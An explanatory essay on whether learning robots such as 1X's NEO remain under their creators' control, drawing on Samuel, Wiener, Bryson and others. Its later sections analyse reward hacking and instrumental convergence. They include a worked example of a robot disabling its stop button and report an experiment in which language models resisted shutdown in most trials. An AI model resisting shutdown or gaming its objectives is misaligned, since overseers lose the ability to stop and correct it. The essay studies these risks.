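# Whether Self-Learning Robots Remain Subject to the Intentions of Their Creators and Controllers

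## What a self-learning robot is and who controls it

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, through parts such as grippers, wheels and legs. Most robots in use today follow instructions that a programmer wrote. A self-learning robot instead runs on a model that engineers trained on examples or by trial and error, and this training sometimes continues after the robot reaches its user. Because nobody wrote out the robot's behaviour, people disagree about whether it does what its makers or users want, as they have long assumed machines do.

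A machine can be a robot without being able to learn. In *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, cites an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes. A typical industrial robot follows a completely defined script, with very little sensing and no learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

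The running example will be NEO, a humanoid household robot made by 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. NEO is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. Its owner is supposed to be able to leave it to fold laundry and tidy shelves.

### How a robot learns a movement

If the owner asks NEO to carry a mug to the kitchen, a language model running on computers outside the robot interprets the speech, according to The Robot Report. Redwood, a vision-language-action model (VLA), generates the movement. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. 1X says Redwood runs on the robot's own processor. Redwood predicts where the joints should go and how fast the pelvis should travel, and 1X's *redwood mobility* describes a separate learned controller that turns those predictions into forces in the legs.

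Redwood and the walking controller are both policies, learned functions that turn sensor readings and instructions into movements. Engineers write a policy as π_θ(a | o, ℓ), the probability of movement a given sensor readings o and instruction ℓ. The θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The robot's behavior comes from this training, so engineers don't write explicit rules for handling objects such as mugs.

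One way to set the weights is to train on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task, often by steering the robot. Training adjusts θ until the policy gives a high probability to what the person did at each moment. (In the simplest version, it minimises the sum of −log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) over all the recorded moments.) The Los Angeles Times followed Fernando Flores, who spends up to eight hours a day at Encord, a San Francisco start-up, repeatedly pouring a cup of coffee with a pair of remote-controlled arms. When he spills, he deletes the recording. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for the remaining data. The policy therefore imitates only the recordings that someone chose to keep. 1X, by contrast, says it trains Redwood on failures as well as successes because failed attempts also carry information.

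The other way is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error towards higher reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the robot did. For walking, a designer might add points for keeping to the requested speed and subtract many for a fall. Training looks for the θ that maximizes the expected total reward, and movements that earned high reward become more frequent. 1X trained NEO's controller for walking, kneeling and climbing stairs by reinforcement learning. Much of this training happens in simulation, where falls do no damage. 1X (2026) reports running many simulated robots in parallel on graphics processors.

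Real systems combine these methods. *leaving 1x*, a post by a departing researcher, lists human-guided DAgger as a standard ingredient of today's VLAs. In DAgger, the policy drives the robot, a person corrects it when it goes wrong, and the corrections join the training data. This addresses a weakness of plain imitation, where a policy trained only on flawless pouring has no examples of how to recover from a bad grip. 1X has also added what it calls a World Model, which generates a short video of how the requested task should look and then converts the video into movements. 1X now describes it as NEO's "cognitive core".

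A robot called "self-learning" may do little of the learning itself. When a NEO robot fails at a chore and a person steers it through, the session improves the base model that 1X maintains for its robots, so much of the learning happens at the company and little in the individual robot. This is a form of fleet learning, in which many robots' experience updates one shared policy. Open-ended learning, in which a robot generates its own goals, is different and much rarer.

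A learned policy can handle more situations than a script can. A script for painting car doors works as long as every door arrives in the same place, but a script for clearing any table in any home would need a rule for each object and each way it could lie. 1X says Redwood can pick up objects it has never seen in rooms it has never entered. A learned policy is also harder to inspect. An engineer can read a script and find the line that sent the arm the wrong way, but the learned parameters θ contain no such line. John Black of Brain Corp told AFP, in a report carried by The Standard (2026), that end-to-end VLAs are "non-deterministic" and "a black box", and nowhere near the safety levels they would need. Black's company sells single-task robots such as floor cleaners, so he has an interest in saying this, but his technical description is fair. Engineers partly compensate by putting fixed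 limits around the learned model, for instance on how hard a hand may grip, so a working robot usually runs a learned policy constrained by written rules.

### The controllers

Here, a controller is any person or body able to set, change or stop what a robot does. A single robot can have seven kinds of controller. Most of the table's details about NEO come from a Czech report, smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

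| Controller | What it typically decides | For NEO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Which data and rewards the policy learns from, and when a new version goes out | 1X, which builds Redwood itself |
| Robot maker | The body, the sensors, the fixed limits, the functions that work on delivery | 1X, which blocks cooking at first |
| Deployer | Where the robot works, for whom, at which tasks | The household, since no business stands in between |
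| Owner or user | Daily chores, closed rooms, whether to share data or admit a teleoperator | The household |
| Teleoperator | Each movement, for as long as the connection lasts | A 1X employee in the United States, or the owner with a headset |
| State | What a firm may sell and how people may use it, and where public money goes | American authorities, for the first customers |
| Intruder | Whatever the break-in gives access to | Anyone who gets into the robot or its network |

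In teleoperation, a human operator steers a robot from a distance. 1X offers this as a feature of NEO called Expert Mode. The owner books a session for a chore the robot cannot yet do and approves a 1X employee's connection by voice or phone. During the session, the employee sees the home through the robot's head cameras, and lights around its ears change colour.

1X occupies three of these rows, but some companies make only the software and others only the body (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What “Safe Robot” Means*, 2026). Encord sells demonstrations to clients such as the Toyota Research Institute, so Flores's choice of what to delete can affect how those clients' robots behave. Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, had a humanoid clean a home there while its operator was in Mexico. A business that uses a robot may not own it. Leasing is already the dominant arrangement for transport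 and logistics robots in the United States, according to the IFR announcement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

States influence self-learning robots through research priorities and training data as well as safety law. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs the country's AI research towards physical uses, with robots as the priority. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 40 state-owned Chinese sites where workers record training data. Through these sites, the state influences what a robot's control policy learns, long before the question of regulating its use arises. Intruders may also gain control of a robot without permission. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports the worry that a hacked household robot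 is worse than a badly chosen cleaner, even if the company vets every operator.

A robot's controllers can want incompatible things, and its design settles some of these conflicts in advance. An owner cannot have NEO cook on the first day, because 1X has blocked cooking. A 1X employee cannot steer NEO into a bathroom that the owner has closed to it. Whether a robot is subject to human intentions therefore depends on whose intentions are meant.

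### Four senses of "subject to"

It also has no answer until somebody says what "subject to" means. People use the phrase in at least four senses, and much of the quarrelling about robots comes from sliding between them. A robot may be subject to a person's intentions in that:

- its goals come from that person (origin);
- its behaviour is what that person meant (match);
- that person can stop or correct it (correction);
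- that person answers for what it does (answerability).

A robot can get its goal from a person and still fail to do what that person wanted, as an early press trial of NEO shows. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot throughout. It took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The goal of closing the dishwasher originated with the operator, and the robot had no competing goal, but the near-fall did not match what the operator intended. The cause may have been the machinery, the operator's skill or the balance software, so the trial does not show whether a learned policy picks up wrong goals.

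Whether a robot acts as intended is also a separate question from whether its owner can correct it. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. An owner with a stop button could in principle halt any of those movements, but would have to be watching and recognise the mistake in time.

Answerability differs from the others because it depends on people and their rules, not on anything inside the robot. A court could hold 1X liable for a fall that no one at 1X intended, foresaw or could have stopped. A robot could also do exactly what its operator intended while the operator, who may be in another country, was hard to hold legally responsible.

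### How things stand in late 2026

Robots that learn are still a small share of all robots. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Rachman and colleagues note that most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines for repetitive work.

Learned policies get the most attention in humanoids, though they can equally drive a plain factory arm. Counts of humanoids vary considerably, partly because companies disagree about which machines to include. Unitree, a Chinese maker of two-legged robots, objects to its competitor Agibot's including models on wheels. The IFR puts 2025 sales at about 7,000, counting only full-size machines above 140 centimetres and excluding consumer and military humanoids, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots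 draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 for the same six months, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

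The newest figures, from Counterpoint, appeared in December in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). They show more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 since January. The 38,000 amount to about one new humanoid for every 130 industrial robots already in place. Full-year forecasts range from Counterpoint's 50,000 to the 90,000 that Bank of America Global Research expects, according to The Straits Times, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000. On Counterpoint's count, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be more than three times the third quarter's to reach 90,000, and nearly three times to reach 82,000. Both forecasts therefore look too high unless the forecasters count more kinds of machine than Counterpoint does.

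Humanoids that have been shipped have also not necessarily been put to work. According to Counterpoint's figures in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 33.6% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing training data, 19% to guiding visitors in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. The two can probably both be right if "commercial" includes theme parks and reception desks. By the third quarter, most of the growth came from service and guide work, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

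It is harder to say how many of these machines act on their own. At the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May 2026, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told AFP that most of the humanoids people see "are being teleoperated" or keep to very specific paths and chores. That is one exhibitor's impression, but the IFR also said in September that most current applications are specialised and often need a human operator. Neither gave a percentage. Demonstrations are poor evidence of autonomy because the operator may be out of sight. When Tesla showed its Optimus robots serving drinks in October 2024, people were controlling some of what the guests saw, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

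In February 2026, BGR judged that 1X's robot NEO could open a door by itself but that anything over 30 seconds was probably too much for it. 1X now invites people to ask NEO for anything and watch it attempt the task autonomously, but does not promise that it will succeed. When 1X introduced the World Model in January, it needed twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement and still had trouble with pouring. 1X employees received the first robots produced, and the company planned to reach some American customers before the end of the year.

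For now, human operators steer many of the robots that are supposed to have escaped human control, so the robots' record so far is limited evidence either way. The steering may not last, because companies use these sessions to train the policies meant to replace the operators.

### Four views and four questions

Four views of the matter recur in the literature and in public argument.

- Robots only carry out their makers' purposes, because every goal they have goes back to somebody who designed, trained or instructed them.
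- Learning takes robots beyond their makers' control, because training produces behaviour that nobody specified and nobody can fully predict.
- Robots serve whoever controls them, and that may be an employer, a government or a thief as easily as the maker or the owner.
- Robots should refuse some orders, including orders from people who are otherwise entitled to give them.

The first three are claims about how things are and the last is a claim about how they ought to be, so a person can hold more than one. They part on four questions, one for each sense of "subject to":

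- Where do a robot's goals come from?
- Does its trained behaviour match what people intended?
- Who can stop or redirect it once it is in use?
- Who answers for the harm it does?

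## The view that robots only carry out their makers' purposes

This view is older than the working computer. Charles Babbage, a nineteenth-century English inventor, designed a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine but never finished it. Ada Lovelace explained the design to English readers in *Notes by the Translator* (1843). She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. The notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) points out that she was warning against exaggerated ideas of its powers. A longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine* shows that she thought the machine's job was to make available what people already know, though she expected it to influence science indirectly by putting familiar truths in a new light.

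The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this "Lady Lovelace's objection" and gave several answers. One was that she could only speak from the evidence she had. Nothing in Babbage's plans suggested a machine that could learn, but it didn't follow that no machine could. (The Analytical Engine was in fact a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed a suitable program could have made it imitate a learning machine.)

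Turing then took up two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine never does anything really new. He asked in reply who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from what they had been taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him because he did his calculations in a hurry. He thought people were wrong to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

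The point about surprise is correct but does little to weaken the view. Whether a machine surprises someone depends on how much that person worked out beforehand, and has little to do with whose purpose the machine serves. The remark about the seed is a stronger objection. If teachers can plant purposes in a person that are still the person's own, the fact that engineers trained a robot doesn't by itself show that its purposes belong to the engineers. Turing proposed building machines this way, by writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it.

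### Samuel's argument

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, defended Lovelace's side in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He was answering Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, who had warned that learning machines may develop strategies that baffle their programmers. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves the core of the reply, which goes roughly like this:

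1. A machine does not work by magic and has no will.
2. Unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
3. Any intention it seems to have is either one that the programmer specified in advance, or a subsidiary intention derived from those by rules that the programmer also specified.
4. The machine cannot do any of this until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
5. Anyone who disagrees must believe in magic, or else believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines do.

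The claim that a machine has no will is close to what Samuel wanted to prove, so his argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. These steps apply even to programs that rewrite their own rules and machines that design better machines. Samuel allowed for both, but argued that a person would still have to tell the program how to do it.

Step 5 is weaker. It leaves out compatibilism, the common philosophical position that a person's will can be real even if physical causes fully determine it. A compatibilist can suppose that a machine might some day have a will without believing in magic, so Samuel hasn't shown that such a machine is impossible. This doesn't refute him on the machines he knew how to build, since a compatibilist would want some reason to think that a program for playing a board game has a will.

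The argument carries more weight coming from Samuel because he had written a program that seemed to be a counterexample. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel knew exactly how the program did this and didn't think it had acquired any purpose of its own.

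### What Samuel chose and what the program learned

The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it could reach, and assumed the opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score. The score was a sum of features of the position, each multiplied by a weight. One feature was the piece advantage, or how far ahead the program was in pieces. Others included mobility (how many squares a side could move to) and control of the centre.

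A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the learning worked. Say that the score is

10 × pieces + *m* × mobility + *c* × centre,

where each feature is the program's count minus the opponent's, and *m* and *c* both start at 1. The program is level on pieces, three ahead on mobility and two behind in the centre, so the position scores 0 + 3 − 2 = 1. It now looks further ahead and finds that good play leads to a position where it is one piece up and level on everything else. That position scores 10. The first score was therefore 9 too low. Mobility had pushed it up, so mobility deserves more weight, and the centre had pulled it down, so the centre deserves less. If *m* becomes 2 and *c* becomes 0.5, the original position scores 6 − 1 = 5, which is a better forecast of the 10 to come.

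Samuel's real program was more cautious. It set the weights from a running record of how often each feature had pointed in the right direction. It also dropped features that did badly and replaced them from a reserve list. For practice it played against a second copy of itself, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning copy won, the other copy received its weights. In the first series of 28 games the learning copy won 16 and lost 12, and its play improved from extremely poor to what Samuel called better than average.

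Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the procedure for changing the weights, and a list of 38 features besides the piece advantage. Play determined which 16 of the 38 were in use at any time, whether each one counted for or against a position, and how heavily. Samuel didn't know which settings were right, and the program kept changing them. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point in those 28 games, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign.

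Samuel fixed the piece advantage because it defined the task, so the program never adjusted it. If he had reversed its sign, from 10 to −10, the program would have played give-away checkers, where a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. Samuel described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

Samuel even had to build in a preference for winning quickly. With two kings against one, almost any move preserves the win, so another version of the program, which learned by storing positions, had no basis for choosing the move that finished the game. Samuel therefore made scores shrink slightly with each move of delay. Several of his early attempts at machine learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

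The checkers program shows that step 2 of the 1960 argument is too strong as stated. The program played better than Samuel could, so he could not have put all of its skill into it. He can still fairly claim that it produced no new *purpose*. It discovered which features of a position were worth having, but they were worth having only because they helped it get ahead in pieces and win. The aims of gaining these features are the "subsidiary intentions" of step 3.

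(People made too much of the program's skill at the time. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* recounts a famous game against a human player, Robert Nealey, and says that Samuel's work left the false impression that checkers was a solved game. The abstract of Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, admits that an improved version still could not outplay the masters. For the argument about purposes, it is enough that the program outplayed its author.)

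Samuel did not change his mind as computers improved. In draft comments on an older paper, Samuel (1981) endorsed Wiener's own 1952 statement that the danger from machines comes from our stupidities and shortcomings, not from an independent will. He complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

### Robots as artefacts

The best-known modern defender of the view is Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has built robots. According to Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, people design, make, own and operate robots, and so determine their goals and behaviour. They may do this directly, by specifying the robot's intelligence, or "even more indirectly by specifying how they acquire their own intelligence". That last clause extends Samuel's step 3 to learning robots. (By "slave" she means a servant that somebody owns, and she thinks it important that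 the servant is not a person.)

Bryson's reasons are partly practical. In the 1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not work at all, and was astonished when well-educated colleagues told her it would be unethical to unplug it. She thinks this confusion wastes human attention and lets institutions avoid responsibility, because an army or a company can blame the machine. In her later writing she stresses that people and corporations decide how robots act.

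One of Bryson's arguments explains why robots exist but not what they aim at. She points out, correctly, that there would be no robots without deliberate human decisions to create them, however indirect the process. Children wouldn't exist without their parents either, but parents don't determine everything their children want. Bryson's answer is that a robot is more like a novel than a child, since it contains no chance unless its author deliberately puts chance in. But engineers who use reinforcement learning do deliberately put chance in, since the method depends on trial and error. They are responsible for choosing the method, but it doesn't follow that they chose the movements it produces.

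Bryson also differs from Samuel on what is possible. In a note added in March 2016 to *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson 2015), she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being with moral claims of its own. Since people will own whatever they manufacture, she concludes that they should choose not to manufacture moral subjects. This advice would be pointless if such machines were impossible. So for Bryson, whether robots remain instruments depends partly on good design, and a careless or ambitious builder could make robots that are not instruments.

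Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, reached a similar position by a different argument in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argues that an action must begin with an intention to act. A computer has internal states that cause its behaviour, but it doesn't form intentions, so it is not a moral agent. She also argues that computers aren't neutral objects, because designers build their intentions into a system, users add their own, and its behaviour results from both. She therefore calls the computer a "moral entity", meaning that it is part of what people do to one another.

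Johnson's account works well for the written rules in a robot like NEO. 1X's block on cooking puts the company's intention into the machine, so it applies even in a kitchen that no 1X employee has ever thought about. The account is harder to apply to a learned movement, such as an odd way of gripping a mug, because the designers may have had no intention about that movement.

### When the rule is "learn from data"

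Samuel could name every feature that his program used because he had deliberately worked on a kind of learning that made this possible. In his 1959 paper, he distinguished it from what he called the neural-net approach, in which a randomly connected network acquires behaviour through reward and punishment. He thought that this approach might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off. NEO's Redwood is a neural network, and nobody gave it a list of the features of mugs. It is therefore unclear whether "derived by the programmer's rules" still means much for a robot like NEO.

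When a robot learns from demonstrations, its programmers still give it a rule, which is to imitate the recordings. But the same rule can produce a policy that pours coffee or one that throws cups, depending on what people do in the recordings. Most of the purpose is therefore in the recordings, whereas Samuel's purpose was in his checkers program, in the sign of one term. The people who make and select the recordings, like Fernando Flores at Encord, usually aren't the programmers. So the view has to include several makers, some of whom have never met.

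It also matters how strictly one takes "derived". If it only means that people set up the training and the training caused the behaviour, it is true of every trained robot, including one that attacked its owner, so it offers no reassurance. If it means that the makers could have worked out the behaviour in advance, it is false, as it already was for Samuel's weights. The useful version, between these two, is that a trained robot has no final aims except those that people gave it, and everything else it learns to seek is a means to them. This would be wrong if somebody found a robot persistently pursuing something that served none of the aims in its training or its instructions.

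On this version, defenders have a good reply to people who point to surprising behaviour, which is that a robot can serve its maker's purpose by means the maker didn't foresee. Samuel's program never learned to play in a conventional manner, and its openings tended to be weak, but it still played to win by the standard he had set. Similarly, a taxi driver who takes a street the passenger has never heard of is still driving to the passenger's address. A critic therefore has to show that the robot was aiming at something else, not just that no engineer predicted what it did.

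The two are hard to tell apart. Samuel could identify the term that defined the task and knew what would happen if he reversed it, but nobody can identify such a term among Redwood's weights. Suppose that an owner asks NEO to tidy the living room, and it pushes a pile of unopened letters into a drawer. This might be an unforeseen means of tidying, or training might have produced a policy that aims at clear surfaces, because tidy rooms in the recordings always had them. One incident isn't enough to tell which. Even in the second case, the view would be right that the aim came from the makers, through their data, although neither 1X nor the owner had wanted it.

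Samuel had noticed a problem of this kind in his own program. The learning procedure was designed to make the score of the present position match the scores of later positions. He noted in a footnote that a program could do this by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its forecasts would then be perfect but unrelated to playing well. The fixed piece advantage prevented this. Without it, the program could have followed Samuel's rules and ended up counting squares, which he did not intend.

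## The view that learning takes robots beyond their makers' control

Samuel was replying to an article that Norbert Wiener had published in *Science* on 6 May 1960. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. He attacked two beliefs that he thought people conflated. The first is that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. The second, which people often take to follow from the first, is that a machine made by man "must remain continually subject to man", so that somebody can always step in and change what it does.

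Wiener argued that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He conceded that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they would never understand. But he warned that they may understand it only after the machine has finished its task, when their criticism is too late to be useful.

### Wiener's four arguments

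Wiener cited Samuel's checkers program as evidence that learning produces unforeseen behaviour. A trick that beats a machine with fixed weights will beat it every time, but the trick stops working against a machine that keeps revising its weights. Wiener thought that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Wiener returned to the point in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book with a preface dated August 1963. He agreed that in one sense the programmer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but he thought Samuel's losses to it showed that Samuel hadn't foreseen all of its habits. Samuel won again after more practice. Wiener also noticed that a learning machine picks up part of its style of play from its opponents. A robot that keeps learning in a home could likewise pick up habits from people who never meant to teach it anything.

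Wiener's argument about **late correction** is that a person who can stop a machine must also know when to stop it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because no signals reach the brain about where the limbs are. Likewise, a working off switch does no good if the person beside it lacks information or gets it too late. This can happen even with a slow machine. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

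NEO is slow enough for an attentive owner to follow most of what it does, but a mug that slips off a 90-centimetre counter reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, and the owner may be in another room. The bottle factory is a better comparison for fleet learning. If an update gave every robot the same slightly harmful habit, it could affect thousands of homes before anyone connected the complaints.

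The most quoted argument is about **literal obedience**. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. He expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. If officers trained one on a war game whose scoring differed from what their country wanted, it could sacrifice the country to win on points. People therefore need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Normally they can be careless about this because they check their progress and turn back when it goes wrong, but they lose that chance if nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over.

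Later developments support this argument only in part. Engineers have since recorded many cases of reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. But designers no longer have to give a robot its instructions as a bare formula. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, a language model, which rejected it and explained why. A good answer in conversation doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and the network that moves a robot's arm may have learned much less about human wishes than the language model that interprets speech. Still, GPT-4o's answer suggests that taking instructions too literally is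 a fault of particular designs rather than of machines in general.

Finally, Wiener saw a contradiction in wanting a servant to be both intelligent, so that it can help, and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

### Why Samuel's reply doesn't meet the case

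Samuel answered that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions come from its programmer. Wiener could have accepted both statements and kept nearly all of his argument. He cites Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember the words that stop it. The broom needs no will of its own to flood the house, because it is only carrying out the goal the boy gave it.

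Samuel's reply is about where a machine's goals come from. Wiener was mostly concerned with whether the machine does what people meant it to do and whether they can correct it in time, so both men could be right.

The servant argument is the exception, because the comparison depends on the Greek slave having wishes of his own. A more modest version works even if the robot has no wishes. An owner who leaves decisions to a machine that makes them better than he does will gradually stop making them himself. If a household lets its robot decide what is rubbish and what to keep, the owners may not notice which things have gone, even though the robot has no wish to control them. The owners have become dependent on the robot, but they can end this by deciding for themselves again.

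Samuel could fairly say that everything on Wiener's list is a human failing, such as a careless instruction, slow supervision or lazy delegation. Wiener largely agreed. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he complained about "gadget worshipers", who like machines because they never talk back, and who are glad to let a device take responsibility for a dangerous decision. But because people cause these problems, Samuel concluded that the machine itself is not the danger. Wiener thought the danger was real whoever was to blame, since blaming a person does not stop the machine.

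### A reason to avoid the off switch

In Wiener's examples, people fail to stop a machine that does nothing to prevent them. A later argument is that a capable machine might prevent people from stopping it, even though it too has no will to live.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The drives he described include self-protection, acquiring resources, and preventing changes to the system's utility function, which is the measure of what it is trying to achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue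 them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, because people feel no drive to file a tax return, yet filing one helps them to get most of the other things they want. Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025).

Applied to a household robot, the argument has these steps:

1. The robot has a goal that lies in the future, such as getting a mug to the kitchen.
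2. It is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps running.
3. It chooses actions by predicting how much each would advance the goal.
4. It can predict that somebody may stop it, and it has some way of making this less likely.
5. Nothing else it aims at outweighs the gain.
6. So it will try to keep people from stopping it.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot has a 90% chance of delivering the mug if left alone. Somebody has a 10% chance of pressing the stop button first, so the robot's overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it disables the button, it loses a little time, but its chance rises to 89%. A robot that aims only to deliver mugs will therefore disable the button, although nobody gave it any wish to survive.

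Now suppose that the designers subtract 0.2 for tampering with the button. Disabling it is then worth 0.69, which is less than 0.81, so the robot leaves the button alone. But a fixed penalty stops working once the next task is valuable enough. If the task counts ten times as much, leaving the button alone is worth 8.1 and disabling it is worth 8.9 − 0.2 = 8.7, so the robot disables it.

The same reasoning applies to retraining. If makers replace a robot's goal, the robot will no longer pursue its present one, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason is more basic than survival, because software can move to another body. If one NEO breaks, a copy of its policy can run in another, but a new version of Redwood could change the behaviour of all of them. He also describes exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become one with different values.

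### Does a trained robot reason this way?

Step 5 has drawn a good deal of criticism. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent won't necessarily use a means just because it would be useful. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that a robot that gives weight to what people want should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on may do harm. This is a good reply for such robots, but part of the dispute is whether training reliably produces them.

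J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, questioned how strong the convergence is by imagining a superintelligent agent whose basic desires are unknown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his finding that if the desires are random, the agent is biased towards keeping them and towards keeping its options open, but the odds that it will act to preserve itself are no better than even. This suggests that people have been too quick to conclude that an agent with almost any goal will try to survive. Engineers don't choose a robot's goals at random, though, so the result doesn't predict how any actual robot will behave.

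The third step is the weakest for present robots. A policy that only imitates demonstrations need not compare possible futures, and if nobody in the recordings dodged an off switch, it has no example of that to imitate. 1X's World Model predicts how the requested task should look, which is different from predicting what would happen to the task if the owner reached for the switch. Even an agent that preferred to keep running would need to have learned how to act on that preference and have some means of interfering with shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system has stable motives of self-preservation.

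Reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour without any such reasoning. If switching a robot off during training cuts its reward short, and some movement happens to make shutdowns rarer, training will make that movement more frequent. The robot needn't represent the switch or its own future. This can happen only if training includes interruptions that the robot can influence, so engineers can look for the problem and design against it.

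The closest evidence comes from language models, which some robots now use to interpret requests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%.

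Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three of the models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next task, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a model that was trying to survive resist more. The results look more like Wiener's literal obedience, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and some of them kept at it. A robot that behaved this way would still be hard to stop, but literal obedience is a different fault from a drive to survive and has a different remedy.

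### Robots that set their own goals

NEO's makers and owners still choose its tasks. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) considers robots that choose some of their own. It doesn't count a driverless underground train as autonomous, because the train follows rules that allow no deviation. In its scheme, autonomy starts with a system that finds its own way to a goal somebody else has set, as in reinforcement learning. A more advanced system also sets its own sub-goals. For example, a robot told to clear a table might decide to practise stacking bowls first. The highest level the paper considers is open-ended learning, where the robot's only assignment is to learn as much as possible. Signals of novelty, surprise or growing competence lead it to new goals, and it learns new skills by pursuing them.

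The levels differ in how much the designers settle in advance. Rules like the train's fix the content of its behaviour, while a general instruction to seek out novelty fixes only the form and leaves open which goals the robot will set itself. Samuel could still say that the programmer supplied the rule that produced these goals. But knowing the rule would do little to help the programmer predict whether the robot will start stacking bowls or dismantling the toaster.

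Van Lier and colleagues admit that the highest level is far from what the robot industry needs, since companies mostly build robots for a purpose. They still expect the techniques to be useful wherever a task is vague or the surroundings keep changing, both of which are true of a home.

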